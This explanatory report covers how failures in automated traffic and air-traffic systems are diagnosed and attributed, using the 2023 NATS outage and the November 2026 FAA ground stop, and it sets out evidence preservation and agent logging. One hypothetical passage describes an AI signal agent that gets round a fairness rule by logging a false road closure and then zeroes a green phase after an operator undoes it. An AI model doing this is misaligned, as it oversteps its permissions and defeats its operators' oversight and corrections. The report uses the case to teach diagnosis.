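# Diagnosing and governing autonomous infrastructure that behaves unpredictably

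## What these systems are and the kinds of cause behind their failures

Autonomous infrastructure consists of systems that run traffic, logistics or public services without a person approving each action, although people set them up and monitor them. Examples include traffic signals that set their own timings, flight-plan processors, driverless taxi fleets, warehouse robots and programs that decide benefit claims. The software may follow rules that an engineer wrote out in full, or it may have learned its behaviour from data.

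When such a system misbehaves, somebody has to determine what kind of cause was behind the failure and whose act or omission produced it. This is called attribution, and it is difficult partly because very different systems go by the same names.

### Three kinds of control

Under fixed rules, engineers specify in advance what the system does with each input. The simplest example is a traffic signal on a timetable. The US Federal Highway Administration's page *Adaptive Signal Control Technology* describes conventional signals as running pre-programmed daily schedules. *红绿灯“换脑”记* (2026), from the Chinese city news account Xi'Fabu, describes older lights in the city that keep alternating red and green at midnight with no cars on the road. Fixed rules can also be elaborate. NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, passes incoming flight plans through FPRSA-R, an ordinary software sub-system without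 AI that extracts the part of each route that crosses UK airspace.

An adaptive signal, which adjusts its timing to the traffic, can also run on fixed rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* describes a cycle in which the system gathers traffic data, assesses performance with an algorithm, and adjusts the lights. That algorithm can be a formula an engineer wrote by hand.

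A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well on recorded or simulated cases, and nobody writes out the resulting rule. Shanghai's police use a trained congestion model at 360 intersections and credit it with a 12.9 per cent rise in average vehicle speed, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026).

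An AI agent takes on a task, plans the steps and uses tools, such as databases or control commands, to carry them out. Since June 2026, agents have controlled the signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) lists five of them, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent continuously scans the network for about thirty types of event, such as a queue spilling back through a junction, and analyses the cause. The optimisation agent then writes a new timing plan, and the control agent sends it to the lights. On a round trip through 58 signals outside peak hours, a driver now typically stops seven or eight times, down from eighteen or nineteen. The newspaper does not describe the models inside the five agents, so calling them "agents" relies on the supplier's account.

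A later Beijing Daily article, *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026), describes a borderline case under the definition of autonomy. In November 2026 the mapping company Amap launched what it calls cloud-controlled traffic lights at nearly a hundred Beijing junctions. The service estimates traffic from drivers who use Amap for navigation and sends suggested timings to the traffic police. If an officer approves each change, the service is only advisory and falls outside the definition. Both articles use the same slogan, that cars once waited for the lights and now the lights watch the cars, so a reader could not tell from the headlines which system is advisory and which applies its own plans.

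Agents are spreading well beyond signals. *综合交通运输大模型智能体创新应用典型案例（第一批）* (2025), a collection of cases from China's Ministry of Transport, includes agents for metro maintenance, ship engine-room inspection and regional highway networks. Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reports that Dubai's transport authority wants motorists to pay fines and renew licences through an AI assistant, and expects to move more than half of its service operations to such assistants within two years.

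### Why the behaviour can surprise the people who built it

Designers always have a set of conditions in mind in which a system should work. For automated vehicles, this set is called the operational design domain. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains that the draft rules required a manufacturer to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting and the behaviour of other road users. The same idea applies to a signal or a flight-plan processor. A system may well keep running outside its domain, but nobody has shown what it will do there.

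NATS received such an input on 28 August 2023, when an airline's flight plan contained two waypoints outside UK airspace with the same name but different locations. According to Computer Weekly, the software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace but did not find it in that section of the plan. It tried the next nearest point, did not find that either, and moved on to another waypoint, where it matched the duplicate name. This exit point was in the wrong place, so the software could not extract a valid UK route from the entry point to it. The primary system raised a critical error and put itself into maintenance mode. NATS reported to the regulator that the backup also went into its fail-safe mode. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights.

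The number of flight plans processed made that event close to inevitable. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* reports that the software had handled 15 million flight plans since 2018 without a loss of both systems. A one-in-15-million input is too rare for most test programmes to catch but common enough to turn up within a few years of service. Scale also makes supervision harder. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) reports that an AI agent in Beijing's Haidian district can generate 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, which is too fast for a person to review each one. Dubai intends to connect every traffic signal in the emirate to a single control centre by early 2027, after which one bad setting could reach all of them.

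Other surprises arise when parts that work well alone are combined. In Xi'an, the roadside sensors, signal controllers and enforcement cameras came from three different makers and used incompatible protocols. Junctions also affect each other, since a green light at one sends a queue to the next. In *CoLLMLight*, Yuan, Lai and Liu (2026) criticise earlier signal agents built on large language models for treating each junction as independent, and propose agents that cooperate. Cooperation should help with the queues, but it also means a wrong estimate at one junction can spread to its neighbours.

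The system also changes after its builders have tested it. A software update can alter timing that another part implicitly relied on. Learned models add a further problem, because nobody can check their rules by reading them. An engineer can print every number in a trained traffic model and still not know whether it will give a green light to one bicycle at three in the morning. The engineer has to test it, and can only test the cases that come to mind.

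### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary computer scientists use for how systems go wrong comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the software overwrites the bad value before using it. When one component does fail, its wrong output acts as an external fault on the next component, which may then fail too.

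In their 2004 definitions, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what a system is for, not against its written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the specification itself was faulty. According to Computer Weekly, the final report on the NATS outage states that the primary system had not failed but had acted as programmed. By the 2004 definitions, the programmed behaviour was still a failure because flight-plan processing stopped.

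Their word "fault" covers almost everything, from a cosmic ray to a burglar. They sort faults by eight criteria and arrive at 31 likely combinations, which suits a taxonomy and is rather a lot for a control room. Five kinds of cause are enough for diagnosing infrastructure, with "fault" in a narrower sense:

- A fault is a defect in hardware, software or configuration that makes a part depart from its specification.
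- In a specification error, the part does what people told or trained it to do, and what they told it is wrong.
- In an interaction failure, each part meets its own specification, and their combination causes the harm.
- In an attack, a person deliberately causes the failure, from outside or inside the organisation.
- In goal-directed behaviour, a system changes its actions as needed to keep bringing about the same outcome, including one its operators did not want.

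"Interaction failure" here differs from "interaction faults" in the 2004 paper, which are any faults that reach a running system from its surroundings. The older scheme sorts human-made faults by the objectives of the people who build or use the system, and has no class for goal-directed behaviour. The closest it comes is a passing remark that unexpected "emergent properties" may appear in future systems, with the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as the example.

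The list omits operator error because this report treats it as a contributing factor, meaning a condition without which the failure would have been less likely, shorter or less harmful. Avižienis and colleagues, by contrast, count operators' mistakes as faults. If a technician types 1,200 seconds for a red phase where the plan called for 120, the result is a configuration fault, and the typing mistake is a contributing factor. Another is that the software accepted a twenty-minute red without a warning. An investigator who stops at the technician's mistake leaves the software able to accept the same error again.

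### A signal that stays red for twenty minutes

In a hypothetical city with adaptive traffic signals, three cars wait where a side street meets a busy main road, and their light stays red for twenty minutes.

Suppose a fault is to blame. Rain gets past a worn seal into the camera above the side street, the picture goes dark, and the camera reports no vehicles. The controller then skips the side street's green phase, as its rules require for an empty approach. In the 2004 vocabulary, the worn seal was a dormant fault until the rain came, the zero vehicle count in the controller's memory is the error, and the missing green is the failure. A dead camera is an extreme case of a common problem. As the National Academies note in a review of adaptive control systems, these systems always work from imperfect measurements because of where their detectors sit, how many there are and how accurate they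 are.

A specification error can cause a failure even when every part works as designed. For example, the city might have asked the software to minimise total waiting over the next 30 seconds, counting every vehicle equally. The main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every three seconds. Stopping it for 25 seconds to release the side street would delay about eight vehicles by an average of 12.5 seconds each, or roughly 104 vehicle-seconds. Leaving the three cars on the side street adds only 3 × 30 = 90 vehicle-seconds, so their light stays red. Thirty seconds later the software repeats the calculation and gets the same result, because it doesn't count the time those drivers have already waited. After forty rounds, they have waited twenty minutes. A fourth car would have raised the side street's delay to 120 vehicle-seconds and turned the light green. The US highway agency lists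 an equitable share of green time among the main benefits of adaptive control, but here nobody included fairness, or even a maximum wait, in the objective.

For an interaction failure, give the junction's controller a sensible rule: once a car has waited 90 seconds, request a green. Give the regional coordinator, from another supplier, an equally sensible one: each new timing plan clears all pending requests and timers. The coordinator used to send a plan every five minutes, and the two rules got along. After a software update it sends one every minute. The 90-second timer never runs out again, and both suppliers can show that their product meets its specification. (A stricter reader might call this a specification error in the system as a whole. If the city had written a specification for the whole, that reader would be right. Often no such document exists.)

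An attacker could cause the same red light by abusing a feature that cities want. Xi'an's new signals recognise ambulances and fire engines and clear the route ahead of them. In the invented city, somebody forges a stream of priority requests for the main road, and the controller grants each one. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external attack usually depends on a weakness already present in the system. Here, the controller accepts requests without checking who sent them. A disgruntled employee with a valid password would also count as an attacker, but would not need that weakness.

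Goal-directed behaviour looks different in one respect, because the system responds to each obstacle by finding another way to the same outcome. In a hypothetical case, the city gives an AI agent the task of reducing stops on the main road, along with tools for issuing timing plans and editing the junction's records. A fixed rule forces a green light after any two-minute wait. The agent records the side street as closed for roadworks, so the rule no longer applies. When an operator deletes the closure, the agent sets the length of the side street's green to zero. Adding a maximum wait would have been enough to correct the software with the bad objective. Nothing in Beijing Daily's account of the Chaoyang agents resembles this case.

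In all of these cases, a driver waiting on the side street sees only a red light. As Avižienis and colleagues explain, users perceive only a system's external state, and these cases differ in their internal state. Drivers on the main road notice nothing wrong. The control room may not learn much more at first, because its screens can show an empty side street, a series of valid timing plans or an approaching ambulance, all of which are normal. Telling an attack from a fault requires access and network records, and telling a goal-directed agent from a badly instructed one requires tests on the agent itself.

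Real failures can also combine several kinds of cause. The camera's fault would have done little harm if the software had treated a dark picture as a missing measurement rather than an empty road. In the experience of Avižienis and colleagues, system failures often result from several coexisting faults.

### What depends on the answer

Misidentifying the cause of a failure leads to the wrong repair, which sometimes seems to work. Restarting the controller would probably clear the queue for a while in most of these cases, but it would not fix the underlying cause in any of them.

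| Cause of the red light | Repair | Other junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Replace the camera and its seal | Stay connected; inspect cameras of the same type |
| Specification error | Add a maximum wait to the objective | Need the same change wherever the objective is in use |
| Interaction failure | Undo the update, then fix how plans and timers combine | At risk wherever the two products meet |
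| Attack | Block the forged requests and close the way in | Disconnect those the attacker could reach |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Withdraw the agent's power to issue commands and edit records | Return all junctions under the agent to fixed timings |

Chaoyang's operators would have to decide whether to disconnect the 62 junctions before anyone knew the cause of the failure. If they disconnected them all because of one wet camera, the whole district would lose its coordinated signals unnecessarily. If they left an intruder connected while they checked the cameras, the intruder could move on to the other 61 junctions.

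The cause of a failure also determines who must be told about it. The maintenance contractor needs to know about a broken camera, and the police need to know about an attack. If the cause is a bad objective or a clash between two products, every other city that bought them needs to know. The draft UN rules for automated vehicles, as Sidley describes them, would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Those rules apply to vehicles, so they would not cover the signal.

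Who pays for a failure depends partly on its cause. A camera maker may owe a replacement under warranty, while a city that wrote a bad objective is mostly responsible for the result. Two suppliers who have both met their contracts will each blame the other. An attacker is liable in principle, but collecting damages is usually hard. If an agent worked around its operators, the claim might fall on the developer, the supplier or the city that gave it the tools. Failures of ordinary automation raise the same question, sometimes over large sums. The NATS outage cost airlines more than £100 million, according to a Guardian figure quoted by iTnews, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* addressed the allocation of financial risks as a separate item.

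## Restoring service and keeping the evidence: the US ground stop of 13 November 2026

Operators usually have to act on a failure before anyone knows its cause, and their actions in the first hours determine how much evidence survives. On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The failure was in an automated telecommunications network that carries radar data and radio traffic to controllers, and no evidence found so far points to AI.

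People suspected AI anyway, because of the timing. The FAA had rolled out an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) nationwide only days earlier (Tangermann, 2026, *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated*). Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, quickly denied any connection (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*). On the first evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a rogue AI, but The Korea Times' *US to resume flights after air traffic network failure sparks chaos* (2026) adds that investigators had ruled out neither. A day later, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford also said he saw no sign of AI (Hindustan Times, *L3Harris, contractor that revamped Trump's Qatar-gifted jet, questioned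 by Sean Duffy*). A denial from a tool's maker is weak evidence, but engineers also traced the trouble to telecommunications equipment at two sites, which is stronger evidence.

### From the first instability to the reopening

The contractor L3Harris owns and operates the network, which links thousands of air traffic sites. Much of it uses time-division multiplexing, an old method that gives each radar or radio circuit its own recurring time slot on a line. L3Harris is moving sites from copper lines to optical fibre. At each converted site, it may install a device from Juniper Networks, a company owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that translates between the old circuits and the newer network. All this equipment forwards data by fixed rules, without a person approving each message.

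An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install one of these devices at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He came back on 13 November, and the new device began sending out connection attempts soon after it was switched on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground*. Controllers' radar and radio signals cut in and out, at times on both the primary and the backup lines. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up.

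According to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk, the flood consisted of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. This destabilised the older equipment. The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic and spread to several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working throughout.

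The trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern Time according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and at 3:36 according to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54, with roughly 3,500 flights in the air, and lifted it at 8:15, four hours and twenty-one minutes later. CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop* gives 3:36 as the time of the order. That would make the stop four hours and thirty-nine minutes long, closer to the "nearly five hours" in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

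The FAA could stop departures without a diagnosis once it knew that controllers could no longer rely on their data, and it did so within about twenty minutes. The aircraft already flying landed safely. Finding the source took hours. L3Harris then blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network became stable.

### Why the cancellation counts differ

Published counts of cancelled flights range from under 4,000 to more than 18,000. Most of the spread comes from differences in when the counting stopped and whose flights it included.

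| Cancelled flights | Period and scope | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3,719 | Friday up to 7 pm, from the tracking site FlightAware | ABC News |
| About 7,000 | Friday up to 9 pm, from FlightAware | Rose and colleagues |
| 9,159 | All of Friday, from FlightAware | CBS News |
| 12,462 | All of Friday, from the FAA, including 9,082 by major airlines | MeriTalk |
| More than 18,000 | Three days | The Straits Times |

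FlightAware's count of delayed flights fell from 10,218 at 7 pm to 7,190 for the whole day, probably because airlines cancelled many of the flights they had delayed. Its final figure for Friday is within 77 of the FAA's figure for major airlines, so the two may cover mostly the same flights. The FAA's larger total includes 3,380 by other operators. The agency cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation on its list.

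Hindustan Times' *FAA outage update* gives more than 12,500 cancellations for Friday and Saturday together, so its closeness to the FAA's Friday total of 12,462 is a coincidence. Adding the 3,800 cancellations FlightAware counted for Saturday to the FAA's Friday total gives about 16,300. Sunday could account for the rest of the three-day figure of 18,000, since airlines had already cancelled some 1,500 Sunday flights when The Korea Times published its report. However, The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* describes the 18,000 as flights disrupted, which might include delays.

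### What blocking two sites showed

When engineers block a site, they are both repairing the network and running an experiment. If the flood stops, something that reached the network through that site was probably sustaining it. In this case the timing also fits, because a technician had just connected new equipment at one of the two sites.

L3Harris blocked two sites, and the FAA said it had also disabled the broadcasting function on the devices where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. Without the exact time of each step and the traffic level after it, nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery.

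L3Harris had replaced the equipment at Amarillo about three weeks earlier and the network had kept working, so the new equipment alone was not enough to cause the flood. Duffy said the work in El Dorado appeared to have triggered the problem in Amarillo, which would mean that Amarillo's equipment had a dormant fault that needed a particular input to set it off.

As a further complication, Duffy later testified that a misconfigured router had created a loop of data, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. Engineers can stop messages circulating in a loop by cutting it at any point, including a site whose equipment is working properly.

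Blocking a site also doesn't reveal what kind of problem it had. A broken device, a wrong setting, a damaged line and an intruder using the site's equipment would all stop affecting the network once L3Harris cut the site off. Two days after the outage, officials still did not know whether the hardware or the installation had caused it. The natural next test is to reconnect the site and see whether the flood returns, but no one should try that with aircraft in the air. By 15 November, FAA staff were examining the equipment in an L3Harris laboratory in Florida.

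### Four accounts of the flood

L3Harris (2026) attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. The company had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, noted that L3Harris named neither the manufacturer nor the two sites.

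The next day, 1 December, Bedford gave a House subcommittee the FAA's preliminary findings, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said that a fault in the primary fibre line at El Dorado, unknown to the technician, had kept the new device from configuring itself. The technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that Bedford also spoke of a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined.

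The Wall Street Journal saw a post-mortem by Cisco, which made the older routers, and Hindustan Times carried the newspaper's report. Cisco said L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on Juniper devices in the wrong locations. Devices with that feature enabled are better suited to the centre of a network, and El Dorado is at the edge. Cisco also said L3Harris prolonged the instability by being slow to detect it.

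HPE says its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail" and is not a router. The company told Burke that it does not make the router that needs the software update.

Most of these claims can be true at once. In a combined account, L3Harris put a device with the broadcasting feature turned on at the edge of the network. A damaged fibre line prevented the device from settling into its configuration, but the technician continued. The device then sent a stream of connection attempts over the backup line, which the older Cisco routers could not handle. HPE's claim fits easily, because a device can follow its settings exactly even if the settings are wrong. The NATS flight-plan software had also acted as programmed. L3Harris's claim fits if "incompatibility" means that the two products clashed in this arrangement. Duffy and Cisco maintain that the products work together when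 properly integrated.

Each company attributes the decisive mistake to someone else. Bedford was partly an exception because he had earlier said he took full responsibility, though his testimony described a bad installation by the contractor.

Cisco and L3Harris disagree over the permanent repair. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that L3Harris had asked Cisco for new software. Switching off the feature at the edge of the network should be enough if Cisco's diagnosis is right, but if L3Harris is right, the older routers remain vulnerable until Cisco changes them. L3Harris's statement does not mention the damaged fibre, so the fibre's role is also unsettled.

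A laboratory could separate these possibilities with four runs, testing an undamaged line and a damaged line, each with the broadcasting feature on and off. If the flood appears on an undamaged line with the feature on, fibre damage was not necessary. If it appears on a damaged line with the feature off, Cisco's explanation is incomplete. Repeating the runs with modified Cisco software would test L3Harris's remedy. By early December none of the parties had published such results.

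The network's earlier record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Duffy said L3Harris had done this kind of maintenance thousands of times, but officials counted only 68 earlier installations of the same Juniper device, all without trouble. If one installation in a hundred met the conditions for a flood, the chance of 68 clean installations in a row would still be 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50 per cent. Bedford told the House that about 1,500 conversions from copper to fibre remained. If each one needed such a device, there would be about fifteen more floods at that rate.

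Under the five kinds of cause, the damaged fibre line was a fault. The setting of the broadcasting feature is harder to classify. If an approved design specified that the feature must be off at edge sites, L3Harris departed from it and the setting was a configuration fault. If no document covered the setting and each product met its own specification, it was an interaction failure. The late detection and the timing of the work were contributing factors. Duffy told senators that his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace, so a technician was doing it on a Friday afternoon.

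### The dispute over the logs

On 2 December Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs from the day of the outage. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access, and that agency officials had begun reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November.

Both statements could be true, because reading a log in a contractor's building is different from holding a copy. An investigator with a copy can search it again when a new theory comes up, compare it with other records and have an outside specialist check it. An investigator who can only read the log on site depends on the contractor for all of that, and for assurance that the file is complete.

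The contract should settle what each party is entitled to. Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?* reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth asked whether it required L3Harris to provide the logs, and Duffy said he had not seen the exact language. The FAA says it has paid more than $7 billion for work on this network since 2002.

Bedford told reporters that the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician. Bedford's account of what the technician had and had not realised about the fibre line must therefore rest on other evidence, such as records or what L3Harris passed on.

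On the day of the hearing, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the department's preliminary review had raised questions about testing, installation and monitoring. The request also covers whether L3Harris broke its contract, misrepresented facts or submitted false claims. L3Harris welcomed the review and promised to cooperate, but a company facing possible false-claims findings has good reason to have its lawyers review everything before handing it over. This is partly why countries often assign safety investigations to separate statutory bodies.

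### The 2009 outage on the same network

The network had failed in a similar way on 19 November 2009, when Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, ran it. That failure also began while a technician was replacing a router and involved ordinary automation.

eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* (2009) reproduces a timeline from the FAA, Harris and the technicians' union. Harris began installing the replacement at 5:00 am Eastern Time at the FAA's Salt Lake City hub. The new router contained an error in its configuration, which blocked three-quarters of the routes across two linked networks. The outage started at 5:08. Engineers then spent more than three hours looking for the source.

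The outage started eight minutes after a router change, which ought to have made the engineers suspect that router first. But other maintenance was under way at a site in Virginia. Routes also appeared to have dropped out of all the main routers, so the engineers suspected a software problem common to them. They checked processor load on a sample of routers and found it normal. The alarms for overloaded processors did not alert anyone. According to the Journal, an FAA report later found that the alerting system had failed.

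From 8:13 to 8:59 the engineers reset the router repeatedly. Data flowed between resets, but the trouble kept coming back. This was evidence against a passing disturbance, which probably would not have returned after the first reset. At 8:59 a technician removed the router card and most services returned. The last sites recovered at 10:30. Hanson reports that the outage delayed 820 flights and that the inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a Harris technician.

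In 2009 the work began before dawn, when few aircraft were flying, but it still disrupted morning flights because engineers took so long to find the source of the problem. After the 2026 outage, the FAA said it would consider moving maintenance at remote sites to the night. That would give engineers a few hours of light traffic, which helps only if they can find the source in that time.

### The order of work in the first hours

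The first task is to put the service into a state where nobody gets hurt and the failure cannot spread. For the FAA this meant holding aircraft on the ground, and for a city with malfunctioning traffic signals it might mean switching them to fixed timings. The stop also gave the FAA more time, because once the 3,500 aircraft had landed, further delay was very expensive for passengers and airlines but no longer endangered aircraft in a crowded sky.

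Before restarting a device, technicians should copy its working memory, which a restart normally erases. In a router, that memory contains the current routing table, queued messages, the list of open connections and the counters that show which line the traffic came from. The saved configuration survives a restart, but it can differ from the one that was running, especially after a technician has forced a change through.

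Stored logs can also be lost, because many devices overwrite their oldest entries when the log is full. At 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, a 100,000-entry log would fill in about seven or eight minutes if the device recorded every attempt. In a flood that began at 3:36, new entries would have replaced those from the first few minutes before the FAA ordered the ground stop.

The response team should also check device clocks at this stage. To find where a flood started, engineers line up records from many devices and look for the earliest abnormal message. If one device's clock is two seconds fast, some 400 to 500 connection attempts will appear on the wrong side of an event. Devices should get their time from a common source, and the team should record how far off each clock is before correcting it. Mixing time zones causes cruder errors. The 2009 timeline puts the start of the outage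 at both 5:08 and 10:08 because it switches from Eastern to Greenwich time.

Contractors and equipment makers hold much of the evidence, so the operator should ask them within the first hour to preserve it. The operator should name the devices and the period, and tell the companies to suspend automatic deletion. It also needs its own copy with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters them. If two parties hold the same hash from the first evening, neither can later accuse the other of editing the log. This would have left less to argue about in the L3Harris dispute on 2 December.

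Finally, one person should record every intervention as it happens, including the time, who made it and what changed afterwards. Separate records of blocking El Dorado, blocking Amarillo and disabling a function on some 60 devices would help engineers distinguish the effects of each action. Where conditions allow, engineers should make one change and wait long enough to see its effect before making the next. The same record should list routine work under way elsewhere, such as the maintenance in Virginia that confused the search in 2009.

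### When speed and evidence conflict

Restarting everything is often the quickest way to restore a service, but it also destroys the most evidence. FlightAware's count of cancellations rose from 3,719 at 7 pm to about 7,000 at 9 pm, or some 27 a minute. As a crude estimate, spending ten minutes copying memory would therefore mean about 270 more cancellations. The true figure is probably lower, because by evening many of those flights had no aircraft or crew in the right place, but it is not zero. An engineer would find it hard to ask a transport secretary for ten minutes to copy a routing table.

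The operator also has to weigh the risk of a second failure. If a restart restores service but the evidence is lost, the operator can't tell when the network will fail again. With 1,500 conversions still to do, the FAA had to choose between stopping the programme and continuing it without understanding the failure. L3Harris suspended installation of the Juniper devices on 17 November.

Isolating the suspect device eases the conflict, because it restores service to everyone else while the device keeps its power and its memory. The team can then copy the memory without rushing. If the device has to go to a laboratory, the team must copy the memory first, since the device will lose power on the way. Spare equipment also helps, because a technician can put a replacement into service and leave the original untouched. If many identical devices are misbehaving, the team can copy the memory of two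 or three and restart the rest.

When lives are at stake, restoration comes first and some evidence will be lost. Operators should decide in advance who may make that choice and how many minutes copying the evidence may take. A tested script that copies a router's memory in thirty seconds causes so little delay that there is little reason to object to running it. The choice is harder during an attack, because cutting off a site may warn an intruder elsewhere in the network.

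Evidence is harder to collect from equipment that controls physical processes, and NIST, the US standards institute, has published separate guidance on this in *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022). A radar link or a signal controller often cannot be switched off for a week while investigators examine it, as an office computer usually can. Some older controllers also have so little storage that they keep hardly any history, so another machine has to be storing their data before a failure starts.

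### What to record before a failure

For ordinary automation, the basic record is the configuration and software version of every device, with the date and author of each change. Traffic counts should go continuously to a separate system that a flood on the main network cannot reach. The operator should also log alarms and whether a person acknowledged them. It should set off test alarms regularly, because in 2009 nobody knew the overload alerts had stopped working until engineers needed them. Duffy complained that L3Harris lacked adequate equipment to monitor the network, and suggested hiring an outside company such as AT&T, Lumen or Verizon to watch it.

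AI agents need a longer record, because their actions depend on text, stored notes and the results of earlier steps as well as on settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for causes in the system itself, such as its training data, in its context, such as a malicious instruction planted in something the agent reads, and in its handling of the task, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, they want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. For an agent that controls infrastructure, this would mean recording at least:

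- the exact model version, its settings and its standing instructions
- everything the agent received, including sensor readings, retrieved documents and messages from people or other agents
- every use of a tool, with the command, the result and the time
- the permissions the agent held, and each occasion when a person approved, changed or reversed its action
- notes the agent stored for later, and any reasoning text the model produced before acting

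In the invented case of the agent that kept a side street's light red, a conventional controller log would contain a road closure, an operator's deletion of it and a green phase of zero seconds, with nothing to connect them. The fuller record would show that the agent had entered the closure and set the green phase to zero, what it had read just before each change, and whether it had noted the operator's deletion. This would not prove that the agent was pursuing a goal, but anyone testing the agent could use the record to recreate the exact situation.

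An agent's behaviour is harder to recreate than a router's because many models can produce different outputs from the same input. The log therefore has to record what the agent did as well as what it was asked. The agent must also be unable to change its own log. In the example, the agent could edit the junction's records, so a log kept among them would be no more trustworthy than the false road closure.

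Privacy and security are reasons to limit such logs. Records of an agent that handles fines or benefit claims will contain personal details, and a full list of commands and permissions would help an attacker. Operators can keep the most sensitive parts encrypted, delete them after a set period unless an incident occurs, and record every access to them.

The supplier may hold all of this, along with the model. If a city rents an agent as an online service and the supplier replaces the model the week after an incident, the city can no longer test the version that failed. Its contract should require the supplier to keep that version available and hand over copies of the logs within hours.

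## Deciding whether a failure was an attack or a fault

Once service is back and the records are safe, investigators can ask whether somebody caused the failure on purpose. A ransom note rarely settles the matter on the first day, and a forged command can leave the same log entry as a mistaken one, but people still guess. Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects traffic for many websites, went down in November 2025 because a file had doubled in size, spread across the network and crashed it. The company's chief executive had first suspected an attack, according to The Week's *Blackouts*.

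Bayesian reasoning is a way to keep such guesses in check. Investigators list the possible explanations and estimate how often each one is behind failures of this sort, before they consider anything particular to the incident. These estimates are the base rates. Then they take the observations one at a time and ask how probable each would be under each explanation. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, and it multiplies the odds:

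odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If an observation is equally probable under an attack and a fault, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however alarming the observation is. Radar feeds cutting out over half a country might be an example, since a flood of data would have that effect whether an attacker or a fault caused it.

Evidence cannot raise the probability of an explanation that investigators have not listed, so their list should include interaction failures and specification errors. To simplify the arithmetic, the example below uses "fault" for every cause that does not involve a deliberate act.

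### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that one in fifty serious failures on a communications network is an attack, so the prior odds of attack are 1 to 49. A serious failure begins minutes after a technician has worked at one site. That timing has a probability of 0.05 if the failure is an attack, because an outside attacker would match it only by luck, and 0.6 if it is a fault, because maintenance often causes faults. Engineers then isolate the site, and service returns. That recovery has a probability of 0.8 if the failure is a fault but only 0.3 if it is an attack, since an intruder would probably have reached other sites too.

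1/49 × 0.05/0.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 1/1,568

The probability of an attack has fallen from 2 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, mostly because of the timing, which divided the odds by twelve. Isolating the site divided them by less than three.

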